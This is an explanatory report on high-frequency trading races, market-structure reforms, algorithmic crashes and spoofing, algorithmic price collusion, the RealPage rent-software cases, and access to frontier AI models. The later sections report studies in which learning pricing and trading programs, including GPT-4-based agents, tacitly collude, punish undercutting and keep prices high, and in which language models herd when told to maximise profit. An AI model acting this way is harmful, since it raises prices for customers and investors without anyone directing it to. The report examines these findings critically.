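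Then share prices jump in Chicago, and every fast firm can work out that the share is now worth £10.03. The offer to sell at £10.01 is now stale, or out of date. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while three rival firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, that firm buys 1,000 shares for 2p less than each is worth. It gains £20 at the market maker's expense, and the other two rivals get an error message. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. Profiting from stale offers in this way is called latency arbitrage, though traders often call it sniping.

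If the four firms are equally fast, each wins a quarter of the races. On average, a sniper then earns £5 per race and the market maker loses £15. The market maker would do better as a sniper unless ordinary investors pay it £20 between races, £15 to cover its losses and £5 to match a sniper's earnings. If investors trade 8,000 shares between races, they pay 0.25p a share. The total stays at £20 if more snipers join. With ten equally fast firms, for example, the market maker loses £18 per race and needs another £2 to match a sniper.

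Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, write the general condition as

λᵢ × s/2 = (λₚ + λₐ) × L

where s is the spread and L is the market maker's average loss when the value jumps and someone takes its offer. The three rates are how often ordinary investors trade (λᵢ), how often public news sets off a race (λₚ), and how often somebody trades on private information (λₐ). In the example, investors pay the market maker £80 between races. £20 of this pays for sniping and the other £60 for losses to better-informed traders. Without the races, the market maker could charge about 0.75p instead of 1p.

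If one of four firms becomes slightly faster than the others, it wins every race and earns £20 instead of £5. Once the others catch up, each firm earns £5 again, minus the cost of the new equipment.

### Shorter opportunities, same profit

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, looked for this pattern in two investments that track the same index of 500 large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices should move together, so when one jumps before the other, a trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the other for a nearly certain profit.

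The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points. Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit from this one pair at roughly $75 million a year.

Competition usually makes a bargain less profitable, as it probably did with walks in baseball. Here, it raised the speed a firm needed to be first but did not shrink the gap between the two prices, because the size of the gap depends on the news and the first firm to arrive takes all of it. Budish and colleagues therefore describe this as an arms race rather than an inefficiency that traders were gradually removing.

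But the constant profit is measured before expenses, so the firms may have become less profitable. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and the New York area that reportedly cost $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. That equals four years of all the profit available from this pair, although firms could also use the cable for other trades. Microwave links were soon faster. Firms have since moved algorithms from software into hardware and rented space next to exchanges' computers, and satellite links between continents were reported in 2021.

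Prices now reflect news sooner, which is one possible defense of the spending. This was a benefit when the delay was minutes or hours, but it is hard to see who outside the race gains when a price is right 90 milliseconds earlier.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, so they leave out the traders who lose a race. To include them, Aquilina and colleagues used messages that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, and cover the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

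The researchers counted a race when at least two traders sent messages for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, or about one a minute. Chance would produce fewer than four pairs of messages as close together as those in a race. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day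 but accounted for about a fifth of the share's trading.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly 20 percent of races the winner had lost money one second later, because some signals were wrong. But the small sums add up, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that sniping costs other traders 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 53p on a trade of £10,000. They divide this by the 3.17 basis points that traders paid in the spread to estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent.

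These figures depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race:

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of trading in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost in basis points of all trading | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Possible cut in the cost of trading | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Worldwide prize in 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

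The worldwide figures are much less certain than the London ones. Aquilina and colleagues applied London's rates to trading volumes elsewhere, although American shares trade on many more exchanges, which creates more chances for a price to be stale. The estimate also leaves out currencies, bonds and futures. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the same method gives about $7 billion. Firms compete for all of these amounts, and nobody knows how much of that money they spend on speed.

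### Who wins and who gets sniped

Six firms won 82 percent of the races to trade FTSE 100 shares and also accounted for over 80 percent of the losses in those races, since they mostly raced each other. One would expect this if only a few firms were fast enough to compete and luck decided which of them won.

Four of the top six firms mainly sniped, taking about five shares in races for every one they offered. The other two also did a lot of market making. Firms outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the shares traded in races, so a large part of the money went from slower firms to faster ones.

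Those slower firms tried to cancel their stale offers in only about 8 percent of races, compared with 35 percent for the top six. By the time a slow firm notices that its price is wrong, it has probably already heard that someone has taken the offer. Posting offers may still be worthwhile for a slow firm. In the earlier example, a slow market maker loses all £20 in every race, but it forgoes no profit from sniping, because it couldn't win a race anyway. It therefore needs the same £20 from investors as a fast market maker and can offer the same prices.

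Unequal access to speed in trading therefore works differently from unequal access in chess. A slower firm can survive by charging for its expected losses, and investors who don't compete on speed bear most of the cost. The amount is trivial for someone who buys shares a few times a year, but a pension fund that trades £1 billion a year would pay about £53,000.

### Cheaper trading for investors

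*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) provides some of the best early evidence that algorithms help investors. Liquidity is how cheaply and quickly people can trade. Algorithms could have reduced it, because better sniping forces market makers to widen their spreads. Hendershott and colleagues also raised the possibility of an unproductive arms race.

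Until 2003, clerks at the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best current prices and could barely keep up. Between January and May of that year, the exchange switched its shares in stages to software that updated these prices automatically. Algorithms benefited because they could now react to fresh prices. Hendershott and colleagues compared shares that had switched with shares that had not yet switched.

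In the most active group, electronic messages rose by about 50 percent, an increase that people typing orders could hardly have caused. For the largest companies, the gap between the midpoint and the posted price narrowed by 0.50 basis points, or about a tenth. The gap that traders paid fell by 0.17 basis points, or about a twentieth. For smaller companies, the estimates using message traffic showed no clear effect, possibly because most of those shares switched on the same final day, leaving little to compare them with.

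The saving came from a fall in adverse selection, the losses that market makers suffer when the other side knows more or reacts faster. Algorithms could replace an outdated offer before someone took it. Market makers' earnings per trade rose, so they kept part of the saving, perhaps because only a few firms had good algorithms at first. The switch also gave human traders more current prices, so algorithms may not explain all of the improvement, but the results fit the broader record. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading clearly improved markets, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

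Those improvements can coexist with a costly race because sniping depends on relative speed. Market makers became much better at withdrawing stale offers when they switched from typing prices to automating them, and they also saved on staff. But when everybody later went from milliseconds to microseconds, snipers gained as much speed as market makers did. Suppose automation cuts the cost of a trade from 10 basis points to 3, and half a basis point of that 3 goes to the winners of races. Investors are 7 basis points better off than before, but could be 7.5 better off without the races.

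### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation and the three buy orders would usually arrive in the same interval, so the cancellation would take effect before anyone could trade. Even if the market maker missed the deadline, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.03 and leave them little profit. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster would benefit only if the news arrived in a particular 5 microseconds just before the deadline, which is 1/20,000 of a tenth-of-a-second interval.

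Other theorists are less optimistic about batch auctions. *Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) argues that an auction may take place before market makers have processed the latest news, so their offers can still be out of date. In the paper's model, batch auctions can make trading more expensive unless they are very frequent or very infrequent.

On 23 March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with South Korean shares before and after the change. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders (adverse selection) rose substantially in Taiwan. Their other costs and profits fell by less, so trading became more expensive overall. In the less active shares, the two effects cancelled out. Some measures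 of how accurately prices reflected information improved and others got worse.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it reports lower spreads, more stable prices and more trading after the change. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest market makers and has a lot to lose from batch auctions. But the disagreement also reflects how hard the effects are to measure. The switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, when the choice of comparison country could matter a lot. Batch auctions also have no continuous spread, so Indriawan and colleagues had to estimate one from the orders left over after each auction.

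Both studies found that trading volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, while Indriawan and colleagues think sniping probably caused it. If a fifth of trading in London took place in races, more volume is poor evidence that investors are better off. Indriawan and colleagues' study is more convincing, partly because its results held over several periods. But the auctions took place every five seconds, an interval 50 times as long as the one Budish and colleagues had in mind.

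The evidence on faster auctions is mixed too. According to HackerNoon's *The Fatal Flaw in High Frequency Trading No One's Talking About*, Zhang and Ibikunle found that auctions lasting less than a second reduced adverse selection but widened spreads. The article also describes a simulation by Graf and colleagues, based on German electricity market data, in which batch auctions reduced both the volume and the cost of trading. In Europe's share markets, traders can choose between such auctions and continuous trading, so a difference in costs may only reflect differences between the traders who chose each.

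Exchanges have little reason to try a design that ends the races, because they earn money from trading volume and the design would remove much of it. By 2021 Cboe was the only American operator with permission to hold such auctions in shares. It planned to run them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading.

### Speed bumps and slower orders

A speed bump, which is a short deliberate delay, requires a much smaller change. The American exchange IEX delays incoming messages by 350 microseconds. The delay also applies to cancellations, so it doesn't help a market maker withdraw an ordinary offer. But IEX itself adjusts certain orders that follow the market price, and the delay gives it time to do so before a sniper's order arrives.

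Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that would take an existing offer. If the market maker in the example is 5 microseconds slower than the snipers, a delay of a few milliseconds gives it time to withdraw its outdated offer before they can take it. But it could also use that time to back out of trades with ordinary investors whenever prices started to move, which would make its posted prices less dependable. Cboe proposed such a delay for its EDGA exchange in 2019, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected it the next year because Cboe had not shown that it was fair to all traders.

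Flow trading, a newer proposal, makes speed nearly worthless by filling orders gradually. If a market maker offers 1,000 shares at a rate of ten per second, a sniper who arrives 10 microseconds before the market maker cancels gets a ten-thousandth of a share. Friedman, Li and López Vargas (2026), in *A Laboratory Test of Flow Trading*, found that flow trading made prices less volatile and trading more liquid than a continuous order book did, with similar volume and efficiency. But each participant in the experiment had a private value for the asset, so the results provide little evidence about races set off by public news.

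In *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, Aldridge (2026) argues for hiding the order book. In the model, traders who can see the queue waste effort timing their orders, so dark pools, which keep orders secret, beat both visible order books and batch auctions. The result holds only if the flow of orders is moderate and adverse selection is limited. Real dark pools also have stale prices, since many copy their prices from public exchanges. An earlier study that Aquilina and colleagues cite put the potential profit from trading on stale prices in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

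### From speed to prediction

Speed now explains only part of what the leading firms earn. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, reported about $20.5 billion in net trading revenue for 2024, several times the estimated worldwide prize from sniping in shares. The comparison is loose because the estimate covers only shares and Jane Street also trades many other assets, but it suggests that most of the firm's revenue comes from something other than sniping.

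Some of the gain from trading algorithms comes from better forecasts. XTX Markets, a London firm that predicts prices with machine learning, made a profit of about £1.3 billion in 2024 and has been building data centres in Finland at a cost of more than €1 billion. XTX uses its computing power mainly to train models on past data, and the models then do the trading.

This kind of competition is harder to judge than a race over public news. A firm that forecasts a price an hour ahead may add information the market didn't have, which moves prices closer to what assets are worth. But part of its profit comes from market makers who know less, and they will charge other investors for the risk. In the formula above, better forecasts raise λₐ instead of λₚ. Batch auctions and speed bumps would do little to prevent this, because a firm with a better forecast loses little by waiting a tenth of a second.

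## What goes wrong when rivals rely on similar algorithms?

Trading firms that train models on the same past prices can end up buying the same shares, much as Go players who studied with engines converged on fewer patterns. For the firms, this can be very costly, because one that sells in a hurry lowers the value of the shares the others hold.

### The quant losses of August 2007

By 2007 many hedge funds used statistical models to pick shares. They bought those they expected to do well and sold short (borrowed and sold) those they expected to do badly. Holding equal amounts of both protected a fund if the whole market fell, but not if another fund with the same holdings had to close its positions.

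Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. A rival hurriedly closes similar positions, which pushes the shares the fund holds down by 1.5 percent and the shares it has sold short up by 1.5 percent. The fund loses $12 million, leaving it with $88 million. If its lenders allow positions of up to eight times its capital, its limit falls from $800 million to $704 million, so it must close about $96 million of positions. That moves prices further against every other fund with a similar model.

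In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) say they think something like this caused the unprecedented losses at such funds in the week of 6 August 2007. They suspect that a trading desk or a fund with several strategies had to sell quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. They simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and sold the winners short. It lost 6.9 percent in three days and gained 5.9 percent on the fourth. With as much borrowing as in the example, a fund using this strategy would have lost about 27 percent of its capital over the three days. If it had cut its positions by then, it would also have missed much of the rebound.

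In a later paper, Khandani and Lo used transaction data to date the selling more precisely. A small wave lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 on the morning of 1 August, and a larger one ran from the opening on 6 August until 1 pm. From 8 August, market makers temporarily withdrew capital, which left fewer firms to take the other side of trades. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from prices and trades and could not identify the seller.

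### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 crash took minutes instead of days. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in a joint report, available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) page. The crash began when a large investor who wanted protection against falling share prices decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on an index of 500 large American companies.

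At 2:32 pm the investor started an algorithm that sold contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same investor had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using several algorithms and some manual trading.

High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading among themselves, the algorithm sells 7,200, although no new investor has arrived to buy.

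High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts at first, then began selling them at about 2:41. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price had fallen by more than 5 percent in under five minutes when an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

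A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move so that somebody could check the data, and many of these systems paused at about the same time. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points but finished the day down 348.

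*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared E-mini trading on the day of the crash with the three days before, using records that identified each trader. High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern when prices fell, holding small positions briefly. This works well when other buyers are waiting, but it could not absorb the 75,000 contracts from one large seller. So the fast traders probably did not start the crash, though they made it worse by competing with that seller for the few remaining buyers.

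People disagree about how much the big order mattered. The exchange's owner, CME Group, pointed out that more than half of the contracts were sold while prices were recovering. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the same order might have done little harm on a calmer day.

### Knight Capital's software fault

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in updating its own software, not because rivals used similar algorithms. It had installed the new software on seven of its eight servers, and the new instructions accidentally switched on an old function that was still on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades and ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

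Other firms could trade profitably against Knight because their software did not have the same fault. This variety confined the damage to Knight, but only better checks inside the company could have prevented it.

### Circuit breakers, order checks and testing

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. American exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent they close for the day. Since 2013 they have also kept each share's trades within a price band, usually 5 percent either side of its recent average for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

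These bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. But on 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds whose prices depend on the shares they hold, and the halts made those funds harder to price. Circuit breakers would have done little in August 2007, because the shares that the hedge funds traded moved in opposite directions, so the market as a whole looked fairly normal.

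Order checks deal with faults inside one firm. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block those that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. Knight was subject to this rule when it failed. The SEC fined it $12 million, the first penalty under the rule.

The European Union (EU) also regulates how firms test their algorithms. Since January 2018 a firm has had to test an algorithm separately from live trading, check that it works with the exchange's systems, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Each year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the past six months. These tests should catch faults like Knight's, but they are less suited to a crash caused by several firms' algorithms together, because no firm can include its rivals' secret programs in its tests.

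### Spoofing

When many algorithms read the same signal, someone who can fake the signal can mislead them all. Many of them estimate where a price is heading from the orders waiting in the book. A simple measure is

imbalance = (orders to buy − orders to sell) / (orders to buy + orders to sell)

With orders to buy 500 contracts and orders to sell 500, the imbalance is zero. A trader who adds orders to sell 1,500 more, slightly above the current price, moves the imbalance to −0.6. Algorithms that expect a fall lower their prices. The trader buys at the lower price, then cancels the sell orders before anybody accepts them. Placing orders intending to cancel them is called spoofing.

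Navinder Singh Sarao did this with E-mini contracts from his parents' house in west London. His software placed several large sell orders at once and moved them whenever the price moved, so they stayed close enough for others to see but were unlikely to trade. He made about $879,000 on the day of the flash crash. Police arrested him in 2015, and the next year he pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he helped prosecutors with other cases.

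Sarao probably did not cause the crash. His orders added to the selling pressure for more than two hours, but he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. The official 2010 report did not mention him.

The US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures markets, and the EU prohibits it as market manipulation. Prosecutors have to prove intent, which is hard because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. Sarao left unusually clear evidence by asking a programmer for a function that would cancel his orders when the price came close.

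### How programs learn to keep prices high

Algorithms can also harm customers when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each earn 10 a day when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. The station that undercuts gains 4 on the first day, but if its rival then matches the low price for two days, it earns 4 less on each of those days than it would have at the high price, and ends up worse off.

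A pricing program can discover this by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps an estimate of what each price is worth in each situation and updates it after every period:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on future profit. The last term lowers the value of a price cut that tends to lead to a price war. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two such programs could learn, without being instructed to cooperate, to charge high prices and to punish a rival that undercut them.

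*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways, they used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any single station.

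Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing algorithms. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins between two rivals rose 28 percent when both adopted and did not change when only one did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent increase would be about 2 cents.

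This pattern is hard to explain by better estimates of demand alone, since those should also benefit a station without rivals. But the data do not show what the programs had learned. Two neighbours might, for instance, have bought software from the same supplier, with rules that made each follow the other's price.

### Collusion in simulated markets

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) ask whether trading algorithms can do something similar. In their simulations, a few speculators know what an asset will be worth, and a market maker sets the price based on the total orders it receives.

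To see the incentives, suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at $100 will soon be worth $112, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Units each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 4 | $108 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | $106 | $18 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3 and 4.5 | $107.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

Both investors earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. When they hold back, the price ends $6 from the true value instead of $4, so it is a less accurate guide for other investors.

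When Dou and colleagues had Q-learning programs act as the speculators, the programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, so an unusually large price move showed that somebody had traded aggressively. The programs responded by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which made it unattractive to stop holding back.

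When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect cheating, yet they still earned more than they would have in full competition. If an aggressive trade made a large loss by bad luck, the program rarely tried it again. If it made a large gain by good luck, the program repeated it until the average came down. The programs therefore undervalued aggressive trading, and they all profited because the others traded cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Both forms made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

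In Dou and colleagues' March 2025 version, all the speculators used identical algorithms, which made collusion easier but was not strictly necessary for it. Dou and colleagues argue that no speculator would want a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profit would disappear. That seems to overestimate the speculators' restraint, since the first to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. The same temptation drove trading firms to race each other to trade at out-of-date prices.

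Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word collusion because the researchers say there was no agreement or intent. The objection matters legally, since competition law mostly targets agreements, but the label makes no difference to an investor who gets a worse price.

### Is the learning too slow to matter?

Critics argue that these results depend on slow learning in very simple settings. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about a million periods to learn. If prices change every hour, that is about 114 years, and no real market stays the same for that long. Dou and colleagues used even longer runs and stopped only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row.

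Frick (2026) replies with a more modern algorithm in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. Q-learning treats every price as a separate option, so a result at one price doesn't change its estimates for nearby prices. Frick's programs also apply each result to similar prices, and they could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly price changes. In 36 percent of tests, the threat of retaliation made a price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a price cut usually raised profit by only a few hundredths of a percent.

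Six years is still a long time, and Frick kept the simple setting of two identical firms, constant costs and no new competitors. But algorithms don't have to do all their learning in real markets. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train them in simulated ones first. A program trained this way could cooperate from the start if its real rivals responded as the simulated ones had.

Language models may not need this training. In experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, pricing programs based on GPT-4 reached high prices within a few hundred periods. So although slow learning is a good objection to the early simulations, it is a weak reason to dismiss the risk. A stronger objection is that the settings were simple, and the German petrol study only partly resolves it.

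### RealPage and the shared rent advisor

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In its lawsuit, the US Justice Department alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. The rivals shared an advisor that could see all their information, as if two chess opponents had hired the same second and each told him their preparation. The case therefore doesn't depend on algorithms learning to retaliate against price cuts.

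Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old, and it may not model local effects below the state level. It must also change the features that limited rent cuts. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

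Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a Tennessee court has approved settlements of their claims. The settlements cover people who rented homes priced with the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether they broke the law.

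Other cases continue. Several states asked a court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their suits (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge in Washington, DC, has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's case (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

The size of the harm is uncertain. The economists Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected home. They also found that landlords using the software cut rents faster in a downturn, so some of the software's effect was quicker adjustment to the market.

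The federal settlement bans the live use of rivals' private data, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* exaggerated in saying it gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". But competing landlords may still take advice from the same model, which could recommend similar rents to all of them. In 2025, New York went further and banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents.

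### Do language models herd?

Traders herd when they copy others and ignore their own information. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee tested language models in a classic experiment in which each trader gets a private clue and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own clues more than human participants had. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be induced to follow the crowd when that was profitable.

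Models can also make the same trade without copying anyone. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can produce good prices from poorly informed traders as long as their errors are independent. Traders who use the same model may share its errors. If n traders each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

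σ × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

If 100 traders each make an estimate with a typical error of 10 percent, the average of their estimates is off by about 1 percent when their errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 5.5 percent, and adding more traders hardly helps.

Little is known about how strongly such errors are correlated in practice. In Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest, six language models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each and the same instructions. Their results ranged from a gain of about 22 percent to a loss of about 63 percent, so they did not all make the same trades. But one short contest can't measure the correlation, and it offers little evidence about what happens when thousands of customers ask the same model.

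Regulators mostly apply their existing rules to these systems. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that their duty to supervise staff and communications also covers AI tools. The SEC proposed special rules on conflicts of interest in predictive software, but withdrew them in June 2025. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems that assess borrowers or price life insurance, but does not list trading algorithms among its high-risk uses.

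An EU law on technology suppliers, in force since January 2025, comes closest to a rule on shared models. Financial firms have to register their suppliers and assess how much they depend on each, and regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. The law could reveal that many traders rely on the same model, but it does not require any of them to switch.

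## How unequal is access to the best AI advisors today?

Any chess player can run the world's strongest engine for free, but a trading firm that wants a better language model than its rivals may be unable to buy the best one. AI laboratories use some of their strongest general models internally before releasing them, and offer others only to selected customers. The models anyone can download are several months behind.

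### Models that stay inside the laboratory

In July and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running experiments with Astra, a model the company meant to release later. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of how its staff use AI, reports that the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence suggested the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent, though work on other models took up most of the difference. Safety concerns can therefore slow a laboratory's own work, but they can also delay a release while some staff can still use the model.

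In October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Outsiders could study the results but not use the model, as with AlphaZero in chess. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws in software.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows how long their staff usually use a model before its release, but that head start adds to any delay after release. If staff use a model for three months before its release and a free model matches it four months after, people who rely on free models are seven months behind the staff.

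### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The research group Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

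That test favors open models because it counts a near-tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

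The average gap in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the comparison with a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports tests of cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private.

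| Measure | Period | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Overall ability (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Cyber skills (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Assembling furniture from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
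| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | – | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | – | 8 to 10 |

Developers can tune a model to do well on the questions in public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. The problems a user brings to an advisor are more like a private benchmark, whose questions developers haven't seen, so the true lag of open-weight models is probably longer than four months.

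All of these figures also measure only past gaps. In June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index yaroslavvb used, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. But the closed model Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and we won't know how long that lead lasts until an open model matches it.

Leads lasted longer in chess than they do in general AI. After Deep Blue's win, commercial engines took five to nine years to match the top humans, and free ones took longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that general models small enough to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. But while last year's chess engine is good enough for almost any player, general models still fail at many tasks. Even a short lead can therefore be valuable, because the newest model may complete a task that a six-month-old one can't.

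### What heavy use costs

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The Rundown AI reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers at $23,000. The median's fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson).

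OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs are presumably lower than these list prices. An outside firm would have to pay closer to the full amount to match the median. At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per person, or $6 million for a team of ten.

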